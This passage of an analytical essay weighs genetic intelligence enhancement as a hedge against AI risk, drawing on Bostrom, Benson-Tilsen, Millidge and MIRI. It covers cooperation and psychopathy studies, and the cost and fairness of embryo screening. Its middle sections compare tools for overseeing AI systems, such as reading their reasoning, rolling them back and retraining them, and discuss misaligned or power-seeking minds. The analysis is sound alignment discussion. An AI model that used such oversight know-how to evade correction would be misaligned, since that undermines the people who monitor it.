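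Bostrom allowed that greater intelligence might not help with every problem. Suppose scientists were going to invent a weapon that gave every later war a one-in-ten chance of destroying civilisation. People would need time to learn to live in peace, and greater intelligence might only bring the weapon sooner. Bostrom thought alignment was different because it depends on theory. Regulation is much more like the weapon case, so his argument doesn't remove the danger that AI will advance faster than a treaty can be agreed.

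Bostrom and Benson-Tilsen both start from the idea that alignment needs a series of difficult insights, but they draw opposite conclusions. Both can be right, because having more researchers is different from having better ones. Suppose capabilities requires 30 years of work and alignment requires 40. Difficult steps that researchers must take in order make up one-fifth of the capabilities work and three-fifths of the alignment work, and researchers can divide the rest among themselves. Capabilities then requires 6 years of difficult steps and 24 years of other work, while alignment requires 24 years of difficult steps and 16 years of other work.

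| Change | Capabilities | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 + 24 = 30 years | 24 + 16 = 40 years |
| Twice as many researchers | 6 + 12 = 18 | 24 + 8 = 32 |
| Difficult steps take a third as long | 2 + 24 = 26 | 8 + 16 = 24 |

Doubling the number of researchers makes alignment finish 14 years after capabilities research instead of 10. Making researchers much better at the difficult steps lets alignment finish first. The proportions are invented, but they illustrate why Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment gains most from extremely able people, while capabilities research also benefits from larger numbers of fairly able ones. Weak enhancement could therefore do harm, even though strong enhancement would help. The harm would probably be tiny, since selecting embryos for a 7-point gain would hardly change the number of very able people.

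The more serious problem is that capabilities research also depends on difficult ideas. Enhanced people would reach working age before superhuman AI only if large training projects stalled or governments stopped them. In either case, finding new ideas would probably be the main remaining way to build it. If difficult steps made up three-fifths of capabilities work too, solving them three times as fast would cut that work from 30 years to 18, while alignment would still take 24. Enhanced people would therefore arrive in time mainly in scenarios where exceptional ability would also speed up dangerous AI most.

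Bostrom's view of alignment is also less secure than it was in 2014, when nobody could experiment on anything like today's models. Much alignment research now consists of such experiments. If they turn out to be enough to solve alignment, exceptional ability will help less than he expected, but his argument becomes stronger if MIRI is right that they won't be enough.

In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing future suffering, lists cognitive enhancement among the areas where it's unclear whether faster progress would be good or bad. The arithmetic supports his caution, because small changes in the assumptions reverse the result and nobody has measured how much AI capabilities or safety research would gain from greater ability.

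### Would abler developers see the danger?

Benson-Tilsen argues that even capabilities researchers might be safer if they were more intelligent. He thinks most AI leaders don't want to kill everyone, and would stop if they fully understood that their work would do so. He compares them to people watching the start of a pandemic. Someone who understands exponential growth well can be alarmed by the first thousand cases, while others wait until the hospitals fill up. He accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them.

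Enhanced people might also make the danger harder to ignore. AI researchers can currently dismiss warnings from clever outsiders who know less about AI. They would find it harder to dismiss a large number of clearly more capable and better informed people who said that nobody should build superhuman AI. But enhanced people might conclude that AI was fairly safe. Their support would then speed up its development, which would be disastrous if they were wrong.

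Some evidence already suggests that understanding the danger doesn't make people stop. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, yet all three companies kept building more capable systems. Benson-Tilsen could reply that these leaders think the risk is real but modest, and that smarter people would see that extinction was close to certain. That would explain the leaders' behaviour, but only if he is right about the size of the risk.

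Bostrom described another reason people might continue. Suppose a technology gives its developer a small benefit but does greater harm to everyone. Even a fairly altruistic developer may decide to build it and take the benefit, because the harm seems unavoidable if someone else will build it anyway. A more intelligent developer could just as easily reason this way. Avoiding this outcome requires an agreement that developers trust one another to keep, so intelligence would help mainly if it made such agreements easier to design and enforce.

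Benson-Tilsen has a more general answer to the objection that enhanced people would end up building dangerous AI. He argues that a society that directs its most able people into work that could kill everyone has a serious problem, and that solving it will require more intelligence. He even questions the sincerity of critics who raise the objection but don't try to fix the underlying problem. But someone can oppose giving a badly run company more money without having to reorganise it first. His answer also works only if enhanced people reform society before they speed up AI, and he expects social change to be slower than research.

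### Would human talent weaken the motive to build superhuman AI?

People who want superhuman AI often promise that it will cure diseases, extend life and make everyone richer. Benson-Tilsen argues that millions of human geniuses could provide many of these benefits, leaving less reason to gamble on AI. He also thinks a more prosperous society would be more patient and have more resources to monitor AI research. He speculates that some AI researchers were drawn to the field partly because school and other children treated them badly. A society with more very able children might look after them better. He has no idea how common this is, and says it could apply to 4 or 40 per cent of such children.

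The obvious objection is that companies build AI because they think they can and expect to make money, not because they are worried about a shortage of geniuses. An AI company can't sell a cure that a university has already found, but it can still sell software that does the work of accountants, programmers and lawyers.

Enhanced people would also struggle to compete with AI on cost. A scientist who earns $500,000 for 2,000 hours of work costs $250 an hour. An equally capable AI system could work all 8,760 hours in a year, so it would be cheaper per hour if it cost less than about $2.2 million a year to run. A company could add a thousand AI workers by copying the software and renting more computers, but to add a thousand enhanced scientists it would have to recruit them from rivals or wait twenty years for more to grow up.

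Even a very successful enhancement programme would add few people by comparison. IVF accounts for roughly 90,000 American births a year. If those children would otherwise have averaged an IQ of 100 and all gained 45 points, about 45,000 a year would have IQs above 145. Country-level estimates by a commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggest that the world already has 6 or 7 million such people, so doubling their number would take more than 130 years. Benson-Tilsen's hopes depend more on the extreme end of the range, where the same programme would produce roughly 125 people a year with IQs above 190. A small group can still benefit everyone, because others can make a cure once someone has discovered it.

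Enhanced people might use AI as a tool instead of competing with it, which would give AI companies a new group of valuable customers. They might also join those companies and improve the technology. A richer world could also afford more chips, data centres and researchers, which is why Yudkowsky feared economic growth. Prosperity would lower the risk only if it made people more cautious about AI faster than it helped them build it.

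Benson-Tilsen has a better answer when the question is whether to ban superhuman AI. He accepts that a single company can say somebody else will build it. Voters considering a worldwide ban can't use that excuse, but they might object that they would be giving up a cure for cancer. If human scientists were already finding such cures, it would be easier to keep public support for a decades-long ban. But enhanced scientists could help only from the 2050s, so the ban would have to survive its first few decades without them. In the meantime, governments could permit specialised AI systems for medicine and biology, which might produce many of the same cures much sooner.

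## Would enhanced people pose an alignment problem of their own?

If governments banned superhuman AI for decades, enhanced people would become the most capable minds on Earth, and everyone else would need a reason to trust them. In November 2025 Beren Millidge argued that aligning them would be harder than aligning AI. MIRI thinks the problem would be manageable if the enhancement were modest. Research on living people slightly supports MIRI's view, since more intelligent people tend to be a little less antisocial. But nobody has studied people as able as the alignment plan requires.

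### Millidge's argument

Millidge imagines enhancement on an industrial scale. He guesses that each child might cost about $100,000, so a trillion dollars, roughly what companies might spend on data centres, would pay for 10 million children a year. Their IQs might reach 300 or more. They would soon make most discoveries and run most of the economy, and everyone else would depend on their goodwill. If they had other priorities, ordinary people could gradually lose all influence or even die out, which is also what people fear from AI.

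He considers humans a bad starting point. People want power, status, pleasure and their own survival, often at other people's expense. Clever sociopaths, and in some circumstances ordinary people, can plan betrayals and coups. Children often learn to repeat what an authority wants to hear without believing it, and researchers worry that AI systems will do the same in training. Wealth and power also tend to make people behave worse.

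Developers can do many things to an AI system that nobody can do to a person:

| | AI system | Enhanced person |
|---|---|---|
| Understand how it learns | Developers choose the learning algorithm and the rewards | Nobody knows how the brain learns or how it represents rewards |
| Read its thoughts | Developers can read its written reasoning and partly decode its internal activity without its noticing | Scans pick up crude signals, and the person knows about the scan |
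| Control its experience | Developers choose the training data and can keep the system in a simulation | Parents and schools control only part of what a child learns |
| Pause it or roll it back | Developers can restore an earlier version and try again | Impossible |
| Change its behaviour | Developers can retrain or edit the network | Persuasion, rewards and punishment work unreliably |
| Copy it | One well-behaved system can do many jobs | Even clones develop differently |

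Scientists would need to know how thousands of genetic variants affect character to give enhanced people good values through their genes. Millidge thinks this is about as hard as predicting what an AI system will learn from its training data, and much slower to study. It would take about 20 years to see how a child turned out, and an AI developer running one experiment a week could finish more than a thousand in that time.

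Genes also only partly determine character. Suppose a polygenic score explained 10 per cent of the variation in kindness, far more than any current score does. Raising a group's average kindness by one SD would require raising its average score by about 3.2 SDs. Even then, about 15 per cent of the children would grow up less kind than today's average person, because the score would leave out most of what makes people kind.

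Millidge concludes that if people can't align a machine they designed and can stop, copy and edit, they have no hope of aligning enhanced humans. The one advantage he sees with enhanced humans is time, because they are decades away and society would have a further 10 to 20 years' warning after the first large group was born. Neuroscientists might learn to read and correct minds by then, but he expects that anyone who understood the brain that well could also build AI by copying its methods.

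His comparison of the tools is fair, although one of them has become less reliable since he wrote because newer AI models are harder to monitor. We can learn less from it about how often developers would need those tools, or whether they would know what to correct.

### MIRI's reply

*Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else. MIRI describes humans as "pre-aligned", because even the most intelligent people share basic social motives with everyone else. It believes that AI, even when trained to sound human, differs hugely from people in how it thinks and what drives it, and doubts that "modestly smarter humans" would differ from other people to a similar degree.

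Under the plan, enhanced people would need only enough ability to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. They would not have to become superintelligences themselves and keep their values intact while their minds grew millions of times larger.

MIRI accepts that a group with this job might try to seize power, and that ordinary problems of supervision and incentives would matter far more than usual. It expects these problems to be solvable provided that the people are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence increases only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution.

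Those conditions are sensible, but they suit adult volunteers better than embryos. An employer can judge adults by how they have treated other people, which is impossible with embryos. An institution could instead wait until enhanced children had grown up and hire the ones who seemed trustworthy. That would protect the AI project from some bad recruits, but the rejected candidates could still work elsewhere.

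Gradual enhancement would take decades. In *People who want genius superbabies*, an online discussion about side effects on personality, one defender of enhancement said that in an ideal world each generation would gain about 10 IQ points, so that people could see how things turned out. If generations are 25 years apart, children with a 30-point gain would be born 50 years after the first group and reach adulthood at about year 70. A ban on superhuman AI would have to last that long, plus the time needed to develop the enhancement method and do the research.

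The problem of trust would remain even if adults could be enhanced. *Biological superintelligence* suggests either upgrading only particularly moral people or making upgrades available to everyone. A critic compared the second option to handing out nuclear weapons widely and found the first more reasonable, but warned that a large upgrade might change a person more than any psychedelic drug, so someone chosen for good character might not keep it.

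### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides are partly talking about different people. MIRI wants researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein, while Millidge is worried about a population with IQs hundreds of points above normal. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a direct reply to Millidge, assumes that a mind's values change fairly smoothly as its structure changes. If so, a slightly modified human raised in a slightly modified society should have values close to ours. This argument works well for small changes but gets weaker as the changes get larger. The people Benson-Tilsen aims for, with IQs around 205, fall between the two groups, and it isn't obvious that MIRI's reassurance applies to them.

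They also imagine different numbers of enhanced people. An institution could vet a few hundred researchers and make them check one another's work, but it couldn't do the same with ten million new adults a year. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement will be available to everyone, because restricting it to morally good people seems to him unworkable and wrong. MIRI's plan therefore has to work even with many enhanced people outside its institution.

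The deepest disagreement is about where human values come from. Millidge thinks the morals people most want AI to have are products of culture. Societies developed them to make cooperation possible, they often run against people's selfish impulses, and people pass them on mainly through language. Language models learn from texts that carry these morals, and he points out that they already understand contemporary morality well. If he is right, enhanced people have no special access to good values just because they are human.

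But a person can know what a society values without caring about it. A psychopath can explain why cruelty is wrong. Most people also feel guilt, affection and sympathy, and those feelings depend on a human brain as well as a human upbringing. This supports MIRI's position, as long as enhancement leaves those feelings alone. Millidge can reply that greed and the desire to dominate also depend on the human brain, so enhanced people would inherit them too.

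*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* adds several reasons to expect better treatment from enhanced people than from AI. They would need the same air, food and climate as everyone else. They would grow up in many different families and countries, so no company would control them all. A law that made it harder to cheat an enhanced child's parents out of their property would protect unenhanced people too. Because enhanced people would grow up slowly, governments would have time to respond.

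The same essay considers a future in which enhanced people form their own state and kill everyone else. It calls this very bad but says it matters that the future would still be human. Someone who mainly wants people now alive to survive would take much less comfort in that.

### A good start or easy correction?

Millidge and MIRI emphasise different advantages. AI is easier to correct, while people may need less correction. A simple formula combines the two:

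chance of a dangerous mind = chance it starts out dangerous × chance nobody corrects it

Millidge's long list of tools doesn't settle whether an enhanced person or an AI system is safer, because that depends on both how likely each is to start out dangerous and how often the danger is corrected. Nobody knows the real numbers, but invented ones can show this. Suppose 1 per cent of enhanced people start out dangerous and society fails to correct 90 per cent of them. A given person then has a 0.9 per cent chance of ending up dangerous. If an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of starting out dangerous and developers correct 90 per cent of such systems, its chance is 5 per cent, so the person is safer. If developers correct 99 per cent, its chance falls to 0.5 per cent and the AI system is safer.

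Millidge counts the variety among people as a disadvantage, since each one might turn out differently. But variety also protects against everyone failing at once. A team of 100 people who each had a 0.9 per cent chance of being dangerous would have about a 60 per cent chance of including at least one dangerous member, but almost no chance of a dangerous majority. If a company ran 100 copies of one AI system, a single hidden fault could affect all of them.

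One commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* relied on this point and could accept a world in which 1 per cent of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the rest could deal with them, though 10 per cent seemed too many. The commenter added that human psychopaths would have a selfish reason to help solve alignment, since a misaligned superintelligence would kill them too. The commenter would also feel comfortable leaving the future to ten enhanced clones of themselves, especially if each had different genetic edits, so that no single side effect could change them all.

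That last detail matters because enhanced people's faults might not be independent. If clinics selected millions of embryos with one polygenic score, any unwanted effect of that score would push all the children in the same direction. Variety also gives little protection if one person can do irreversible damage alone, for example by stealing an unfinished superintelligence.

### Does intelligence make people more cooperative?

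In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos tested whether groups of more intelligent people cooperate better. They gave students a reasoning test, then divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them why. Within each group, pairs of students repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. Each player earned 48 points a round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other 12.

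After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance that the same pair would play again. A player who defected gained 2 points immediately but could lose 23 points in every later round if the partner retaliated. With an average of three more rounds to come, that loss would average 69 points.

The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at the start. With experience, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40 per cent in the lower-scoring ones. Students in the lower-scoring groups defected more often just after both players had cooperated, which suggests they had trouble sticking to a profitable strategy.

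The two groups were equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel good, so kindness does not explain the difference. When the experimenters lowered the chance of another round to 50 per cent, both groups cooperated little, apart from one unusual session. Proto and colleagues concluded that more intelligent players are "not unconditional cooperators". *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* describes a similar finding by Yamagishi and colleagues, who linked self-interested choices to higher IQ but thought these players were selfish mainly when they expected no future consequences.

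In a later experiment, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, compared groups separated by IQ with mixed groups. Players with IQs between 76 and 106 cooperated much more and earned more in mixed groups. Players with IQs between 102 and 127 earned less in mixed groups than among themselves, and were slower to forgive a partner who had defected. Overall cooperation was still higher in the mixed groups, which is encouraging for a society that includes enhanced and unenhanced people.

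Those players didn't know their partners' scores, but enhanced people often would. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players had less trust in partners who scored lower. In another game, where the players had to agree on one of two outcomes but preferred different ones, more intelligent players tried to force their favourite when the difference in payoffs was small, but gave way when it was larger.

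The experiments give some reason to expect enhanced people to keep agreements that benefit them. But players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate partly because their partners can retaliate, and someone who could avoid retaliation would lose nothing by defecting. Building a superintelligence could put people in that position, since whoever controlled it might never need anyone else's cooperation. Enhanced people could also cooperate with one another to take advantage of everyone else.

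### Intelligence and antisocial traits

Studies covering 27,094 people and 105 correlations suggest that more intelligent people are slightly less psychopathic. The table shows how much each trait would change with a 45-point gain in IQ (three standard deviations) if the relationship were causal and stayed the same at higher levels of intelligence.

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Change with a 45-point gain |
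|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy overall | −0.07 | 0.21 SDs lower |
| Its interpersonal side, such as charm and manipulation | +0.14 | 0.42 SDs higher |
| Its emotional side, such as callousness and lack of remorse | −0.16 | 0.48 SDs lower |
| Antisocial personality disorder | −0.13 | 0.39 SDs lower |
| Conduct disorder | −0.11 | 0.33 SDs lower |

If 1 per cent of people today count as psychopaths, about 0.55 per cent of people with a 45-point gain would. In a group of 10,000, that would be about 55 people instead of 100, but each would be far more capable. If each did more than about twice as much harm as an ordinary psychopath, the total harm would rise.

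The positive correlation for charm and manipulation is more worrying, because these traits would be the hardest for other people to guard against. On the same assumptions, the share of people as manipulative as today's top 1 per cent would rise to about 2.7 per cent, though they would tend to be less callous. The figure for each side of psychopathy is less certain than the overall figure, because it comes from only 6 to 12 results.

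Studies disagree on whether intelligence is linked to Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain. According to *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress*, O'Boyle and colleagues found no link between intelligence and Machiavellianism, psychopathy or narcissism. A later meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones linked Machiavellianism to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Neither result suggests that ordinary differences in intelligence have a large effect on whether people are good or bad.

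### Would selecting for intelligence change character?

Genetic enhancement could also change personality through pleiotropy. If some variants that raise intelligence also affect personality, selecting for them would change personality even if higher intelligence itself doesn't.

Herasight's scientists looked for such effects by comparing their intelligence score with 20 psychological traits in more than 5,600 American children aged nine or ten. For each extra SD of the score, aggressive and rule-breaking behaviour was 0.095 SDs lower, symptoms of ADHD were 0.116 SDs lower, psychotic-like experiences were 0.126 SDs lower, and positive mood was 0.103 SDs higher. Autistic traits were 0.039 SDs lower, but with 20 traits tested, a difference that small could easily be chance.

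These effects closely matched those of the children's measured intelligence, which suggests that the score affects behaviour mainly through intelligence. But the children were unrelated, so differences between their families may explain part of these results. The scientists also compared adult British siblings on a few traits, where family background can't explain the results. Siblings with higher scores were slightly less neurotic and more satisfied with their friendships.

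The screen couldn't reveal changes in traits nobody measured. In *People who want genius superbabies*, the original poster compared enhanced children to AI models that are tuned to do well on tests but are unpleasant to deal with. Selection might change taste, emotional depth or moral intuition without anyone noticing for decades.

A defender of enhancement gave three reasons to expect only mild effects. First, most known personality traits correlate with IQ at below 0.3. Second, so many variants are available that thousands of combinations could add 50 IQ points, and clinics could avoid the ones with known drawbacks. Third, children produced by selection would have natural genomes, so scientists could study living people with similarly high scores before anyone selected for such scores.

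The first reason holds only if personality depends on intelligence itself. A 50-point gain is 3.3 SDs of IQ, so a trait that has a correlation of 0.25 with IQ would change by about 0.8 SDs. But producing that gain with Herasight's score would mean raising the score by 7.4 SDs. If the score's variants also affected kindness directly, giving the score a correlation of −0.1 with kindness, a 50-point gain would lower average kindness by 0.74 SDs. Nearly 30 per cent of the children would be as unkind as today's least kind 10 per cent. Scientists could easily detect a correlation of −0.1 in 5,000 people if they had a good measure of kindness, but they don't have one.

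Studies of living people with very high scores provide only limited evidence about enhanced people. Among 5,700 children, the highest score would typically be about 3.7 SDs above average. A 30-point gain requires raising the score by 4.4 SDs, so a typical child with that gain would outscore everyone in the sample. The cooperation experiments have the same limitation, since the highest IQ among players in the 2022 study was only 127. A weak, steady trend in the middle of the range doesn't rule out a sharp change beyond it. The people in these studies also lived among others who could understand and punish them, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act with much more power.

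The traits a genetic score selects for depend on the data used to build it. A score built from years of schooling would also select for whatever else keeps people in education, such as patience or obedience. A commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* pointed out that if many people in a genetic study cheated on the intelligence test, selecting for high scores could favour dishonesty.

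### Ability without wisdom

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement would be dangerous unless people also became more moral. Scientific progress makes it easier for a few people to cause enormous harm, for instance with a biological weapon. Enhancement would speed up that progress, so the danger would grow even if most people were decent.

If each person able to build such a weapon has a chance p of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one of n people does so is:

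1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each capable person poses a one-in-a-million risk per year, 10,000 such people pose a combined yearly risk of about 1 per cent, and a million pose a risk of about 63 per cent. Enhancement could increase the number of capable people by making difficult work easier. To keep the combined risk constant, the risk per person would have to fall as fast as the number of capable people rose, and the small correlations between intelligence and antisocial behaviour suggest that it wouldn't.

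Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that selecting for IQ could make people more capable without making them wiser. He compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength, which would be a disaster, though the child might do little harm if he also gained an adult's self-control. Benson-Tilsen also worries that the first parents to use enhancement, if they were willing to ignore a widespread taboo, might be unusually reckless or overconfident and might raise their children to be the same. Those children could grow up with little loyalty to society if other people persecuted them.

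Persson and Savulescu wanted research on cognitive enhancement to go together with research on moral enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or other biological methods to make people behave better. They thought moral enhancement was possible in principle but probably a long way off. The philosopher Elizabeth Fenton replied that their position creates a dilemma, since scientists might need cognitive enhancement to make the discoveries that moral enhancement depends on. The philosopher John Harris argued that better reasoning is itself a form of moral enhancement, because people often do harm by misjudging the consequences. He also objected that people who couldn't choose to do wrong would no longer be free.

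Harris's first point is plausible for harm caused by prejudice or carelessness, but it doesn't apply to people who understand the harm and don't mind it. His objection about freedom applies to a treatment that makes wrongdoing impossible. It is weaker against one that makes people somewhat more sympathetic, since we don't usually think naturally kind people lack freedom.

Selecting against severe antisocial traits might be easier than selecting for virtue. *Genetic enhancement as a cause area* reports that 93 per cent of twin studies of specific personality disorders, and 63 per cent of those of social values, fit a model in which relatives resemble each other only because the effects of their genes add up. This is encouraging because polygenic scores add up such effects, although researchers would still need far more data. Psychologists can also agree more easily on what counts as a severe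 disorder than on what counts as wisdom.

However, parents might not want very altruistic children. One participant in *People who want genius superbabies* warned that unscrupulous people could exploit such children. Some parents would probably also select against autism, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Another participant feared that this would remove some of the most original minds, and alignment researchers may need that originality.

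### How far may society go in correcting people?

Developers can delete or retrain a misbehaving AI system without its permission, and most people currently see little wrong with that. Millidge asks what anyone would do if 10 per cent of a group of enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths planning to take over. Executing them, imprisoning them for life or brainwashing them would be monstrous. Even milder measures, such as reading their thoughts or limiting what they may learn, would be serious abuses if they hadn't committed a crime.

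Shaping children's characters before birth also raises objections. In the discussion of *Genomic emancipation*, one commenter accepted that parents might improve a child's abilities but considered it very immoral to choose a personality. The commenter asked how readers would feel if someone had altered their core personality to suit that person's needs. Parents already influence character through upbringing, but children can dispute what their parents teach them in a way that they can't dispute their genes.

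*The principle of genomic liberty* proposes that parents should have the right to choose their children's genomes without state interference, with some exceptions. This would prevent a government from breeding obedient citizens, and also from requiring parents who selected for intelligence to select for kindness too, unless that requirement counted as one of the exceptions. A society that adopted the principle would have to rely mostly on parents' good sense to meet MIRI's condition that enhanced people be altruistic.

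The remaining controls are the ones institutions already use on people whose thoughts they can't read. An AI project could require several people to approve each important step, keep any one person from accessing the whole system, and let outsiders inspect the work. These rules don't depend on knowing who is trustworthy, and they would be fair if they applied to everyone. But somebody has to notice when people break them. Benson-Tilsen expects society to be worse at detecting and punishing lies and mistakes by people much more intelligent than its inspectors. Enhanced people would therefore have to do much of the checking themselves, which works only if most of them are honest.

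### Would their values drift?

Even if the first enhanced generation had good values, later ones might not. Millidge points out that today's values would look like a moral collapse to most past societies. People now consider many of those changes progress, but he sees no objective way to prove it. He expects enhanced people's values to keep changing too, perhaps faster, as technology transforms their lives. The argument that whatever values they end up with must be the right ones would also excuse any values an AI system ended up with.

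*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* replies that some ways of changing values are better than others. The values people reach by learning more and thinking carefully have some claim to be the ones they should have held all along, unlike those of a new kind of mind that replaces people and happens to want something else. The distinction is reasonable, and slow change makes it easier to apply because each generation can argue with the next. The distinction helps less if the younger generation is so much more intelligent that the older one can't tell a good argument from a clever rationalisation.

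Genetic selection could also change people's values without anyone being persuaded. Suppose parents in each generation chose embryos predisposed to be slightly more competitive, raising the average by 0.3 standard deviations. After five generations the average would have risen by 1.5 standard deviations, and about 93 per cent of people would be more competitive than today's average person. The changes might speed up, because each generation would choose the next one's traits according to its own altered preferences.

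The participants in *People who want genius superbabies* disagreed about whether society could undo enhancement. One thought most of the effects would disappear within a generation through regression to the mean, the tendency of exceptional parents to have less exceptional children. That is true of ability that comes from luck or upbringing, but children inherit genetic gains. If a person with a 30-point gain has children with an unenhanced partner, the children inherit about 15 points of it on average, and the grandchildren inherit about 7 or 8 if the children's partners are also unenhanced. If both parents have the full gain, their children inherit nearly all of it. The original poster expected enhanced people to want children like themselves and to refuse any request to go back. Unenhanced people could then reverse the change only by controlling who had children with whom, or by forcing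 enhanced parents to use embryo selection.

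## Who would get enhancement, and would it divide people?

Companies have scored embryos for only a few hundred couples so far, and most people couldn't afford the service. At today's gains this inequality hardly affects society's ability to manage AI. Suppose two groups of children would have had the same average IQ, but embryo selection raises one group's average by 7 points. A randomly chosen child from that group would outscore one from the other group about 63 per cent of the time. With a 30-point gain this would rise to 92 per cent, and with a 45-point gain to 98 per cent. Whoever got strong enhancement first would therefore probably do much of the hardest work, including work on AI, and could pass the advantage on to their children.

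### Prices and uptake

Nucleus charges about $6,000 to score a couple's embryos, according to Komando. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports prices of up to $50,000 elsewhere. Herasight has also sold a cheaper service that covers health but not IQ, although the same DNA data would be enough to predict IQ. IVF costs extra. According to D'Agostino, one cycle starts at around $15,000, and a Nucleus package that includes IVF costs about $40,000.

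If choosing among ten usable embryos gives a gain of 7 IQ points, a couple already having IVF would pay Nucleus about $860 per expected point. A couple who didn't otherwise need IVF would pay about $3,000 per point, even if one cycle was enough. Live Science (2026) notes that Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for Americans on low incomes, doesn't cover IVF.

The companies told Michigan Public that they had helped create dozens, possibly hundreds, of screened babies. Even if all had been born in the United States in one year, they would probably make up less than 1 per cent of that year's IVF births. The Washington Post's *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies* describes the typical early customers as data-obsessed people who buy smart rings and get full-body scans every year.

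However, screening is becoming easier to get. Herasight's *ImputePGTA* describes a way to reconstruct an embryo's genome from its parents' DNA and a routine chromosome test that many clinics already run. Couples in other countries could then get IQ predictions through their local clinic, though they would still have to pay for IVF.

### Whose embryos can the scores predict?

Lower prices wouldn't give everyone the same benefit, because the scores are less accurate outside European populations. Herasight reports that its score kept 66 per cent of its effect in a sample of 1,491 African American children. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 52 to 80 per cent, so the loss is almost certainly real. For East Asian Americans the interval is about 13 to 105 per cent, so there may be no loss at all. The score kept 88 per cent of its effect in South Asian Americans, but that figure is almost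 useless because it comes from only 42 children.

The loss reduces an African American couple's gain by only 2 or 3 IQ points today, but the reduction would be much larger under strong enhancement. If a laboratory raised every embryo's score by the amount that adds 45 points for children of European ancestry, African American children would gain only about 30. The technology would then create a 15-point difference between the two groups even if both had equal access to it.

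That projection is conjecture, since it assumes the score would lose the same share of its effect at extreme values. Scientists could also narrow the difference by studying more varied populations, or by editing variants they knew to be causal instead of relying on markers. But companies would have to do that work before they sold strong enhancement, because a better score couldn't help children who had already been born.

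### What people say and what they choose

Surveys suggest that many parents would want to select for intelligence if it were cheap. Edmond Awad of the University of Exeter led one published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* describes how his team divided 1,467 American adults into two groups. The team asked 735 people whether they would test their embryos for four attributes. It gave the other 732 people information about the genetic risks of pairs of embryos and asked which embryo they would choose from each pair.

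| Attribute | Share who would test for it | Drop in the chance of choosing an embryo at above-average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 percentage points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

Overall, 61 per cent were open to testing for non-medical traits. On average, people were more willing to test for the two medical conditions, but this preference largely disappeared when they had to choose an embryo. They avoided a raised chance of low IQ much more often than a raised chance of impaired vision. A sample of 623 Chinese adults showed the same pattern, with slightly larger effects. Awad calls this deliberate ignorance, because people are uneasy about asking for the information but use it once they have it.

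The journal accepted the study's design before the researchers collected any data, so they couldn't adjust their hypotheses to fit the results. But the choices were hypothetical, and the scenarios made IQ predictions seem as reliable as disease predictions. The researchers also asked about avoiding low IQ, which may sound more acceptable than seeking high IQ. They think this could explain much of the difference from earlier surveys. In one of those surveys, Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*, nearly three-quarters of American adults supported screening for health conditions or traits, but only about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease.

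*Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023) describes a survey closer to the choice that ambitious parents would face. Researchers asked Americans whether they would use a service that raised their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 per cent to 5 per cent. About 38 per cent said they would probably use embryo screening for this, 28 per cent gene editing and 68 per cent an SAT preparation course. Graduates and people under 35 were more willing to use screening, according to *US survey finds high interest in polygenic screening, genetic editing of embryos* (Medical Xpress, 2023).

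The researchers told some people that nine in ten others used the service and told the rest that only one in ten did. People were more willing to use it when they thought it was common. This supports Fechtel's worry about competition between parents in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026). Nucleus ran advertisements in the New York subway urging passengers to "Have a smarter baby", and Fechtel argues that the mere availability of screening makes parents ask whether they are doing enough. Uptake could therefore rise quickly once it passed some level, although no one knows what that level is.

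### Open access

Benson-Tilsen assumes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that anyone who wanted enhancement could have it. He thinks there is a strong moral case for sharing an effective method, and that withholding one, even with good intentions, would cause justified conflict. The same technology lets parents protect their children from disease, so he thinks society has a strong claim to equal access once companies have paid for the expensive early development. Assuming open access also makes for a harder test of his argument, because if enhancement lowers the risk from AI even when nobody controls who gets it, the case for it doesn't depend on finding virtuous recipients.

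This arrangement would produce the most alignment researchers. It would also produce more able inspectors, diplomats and officials, who would be harder for a brilliant AI developer to mislead. But it would also supply AI companies with talent, and nobody would vet the children or their parents.

Free access would be expensive, and many people would still go without. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, so one IVF cycle and a Nucleus screening for each would cost about $76 billion at today's prices, and most women need more than one cycle. IVF is also physically gruelling, and some people reject it on principle. In the 2023 survey, only 38 per cent were inclined to use embryo screening, even when told to assume that it was free and safe and that they were already having IVF. Free access might therefore divide people by belief instead of by income.

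### Access by wealth

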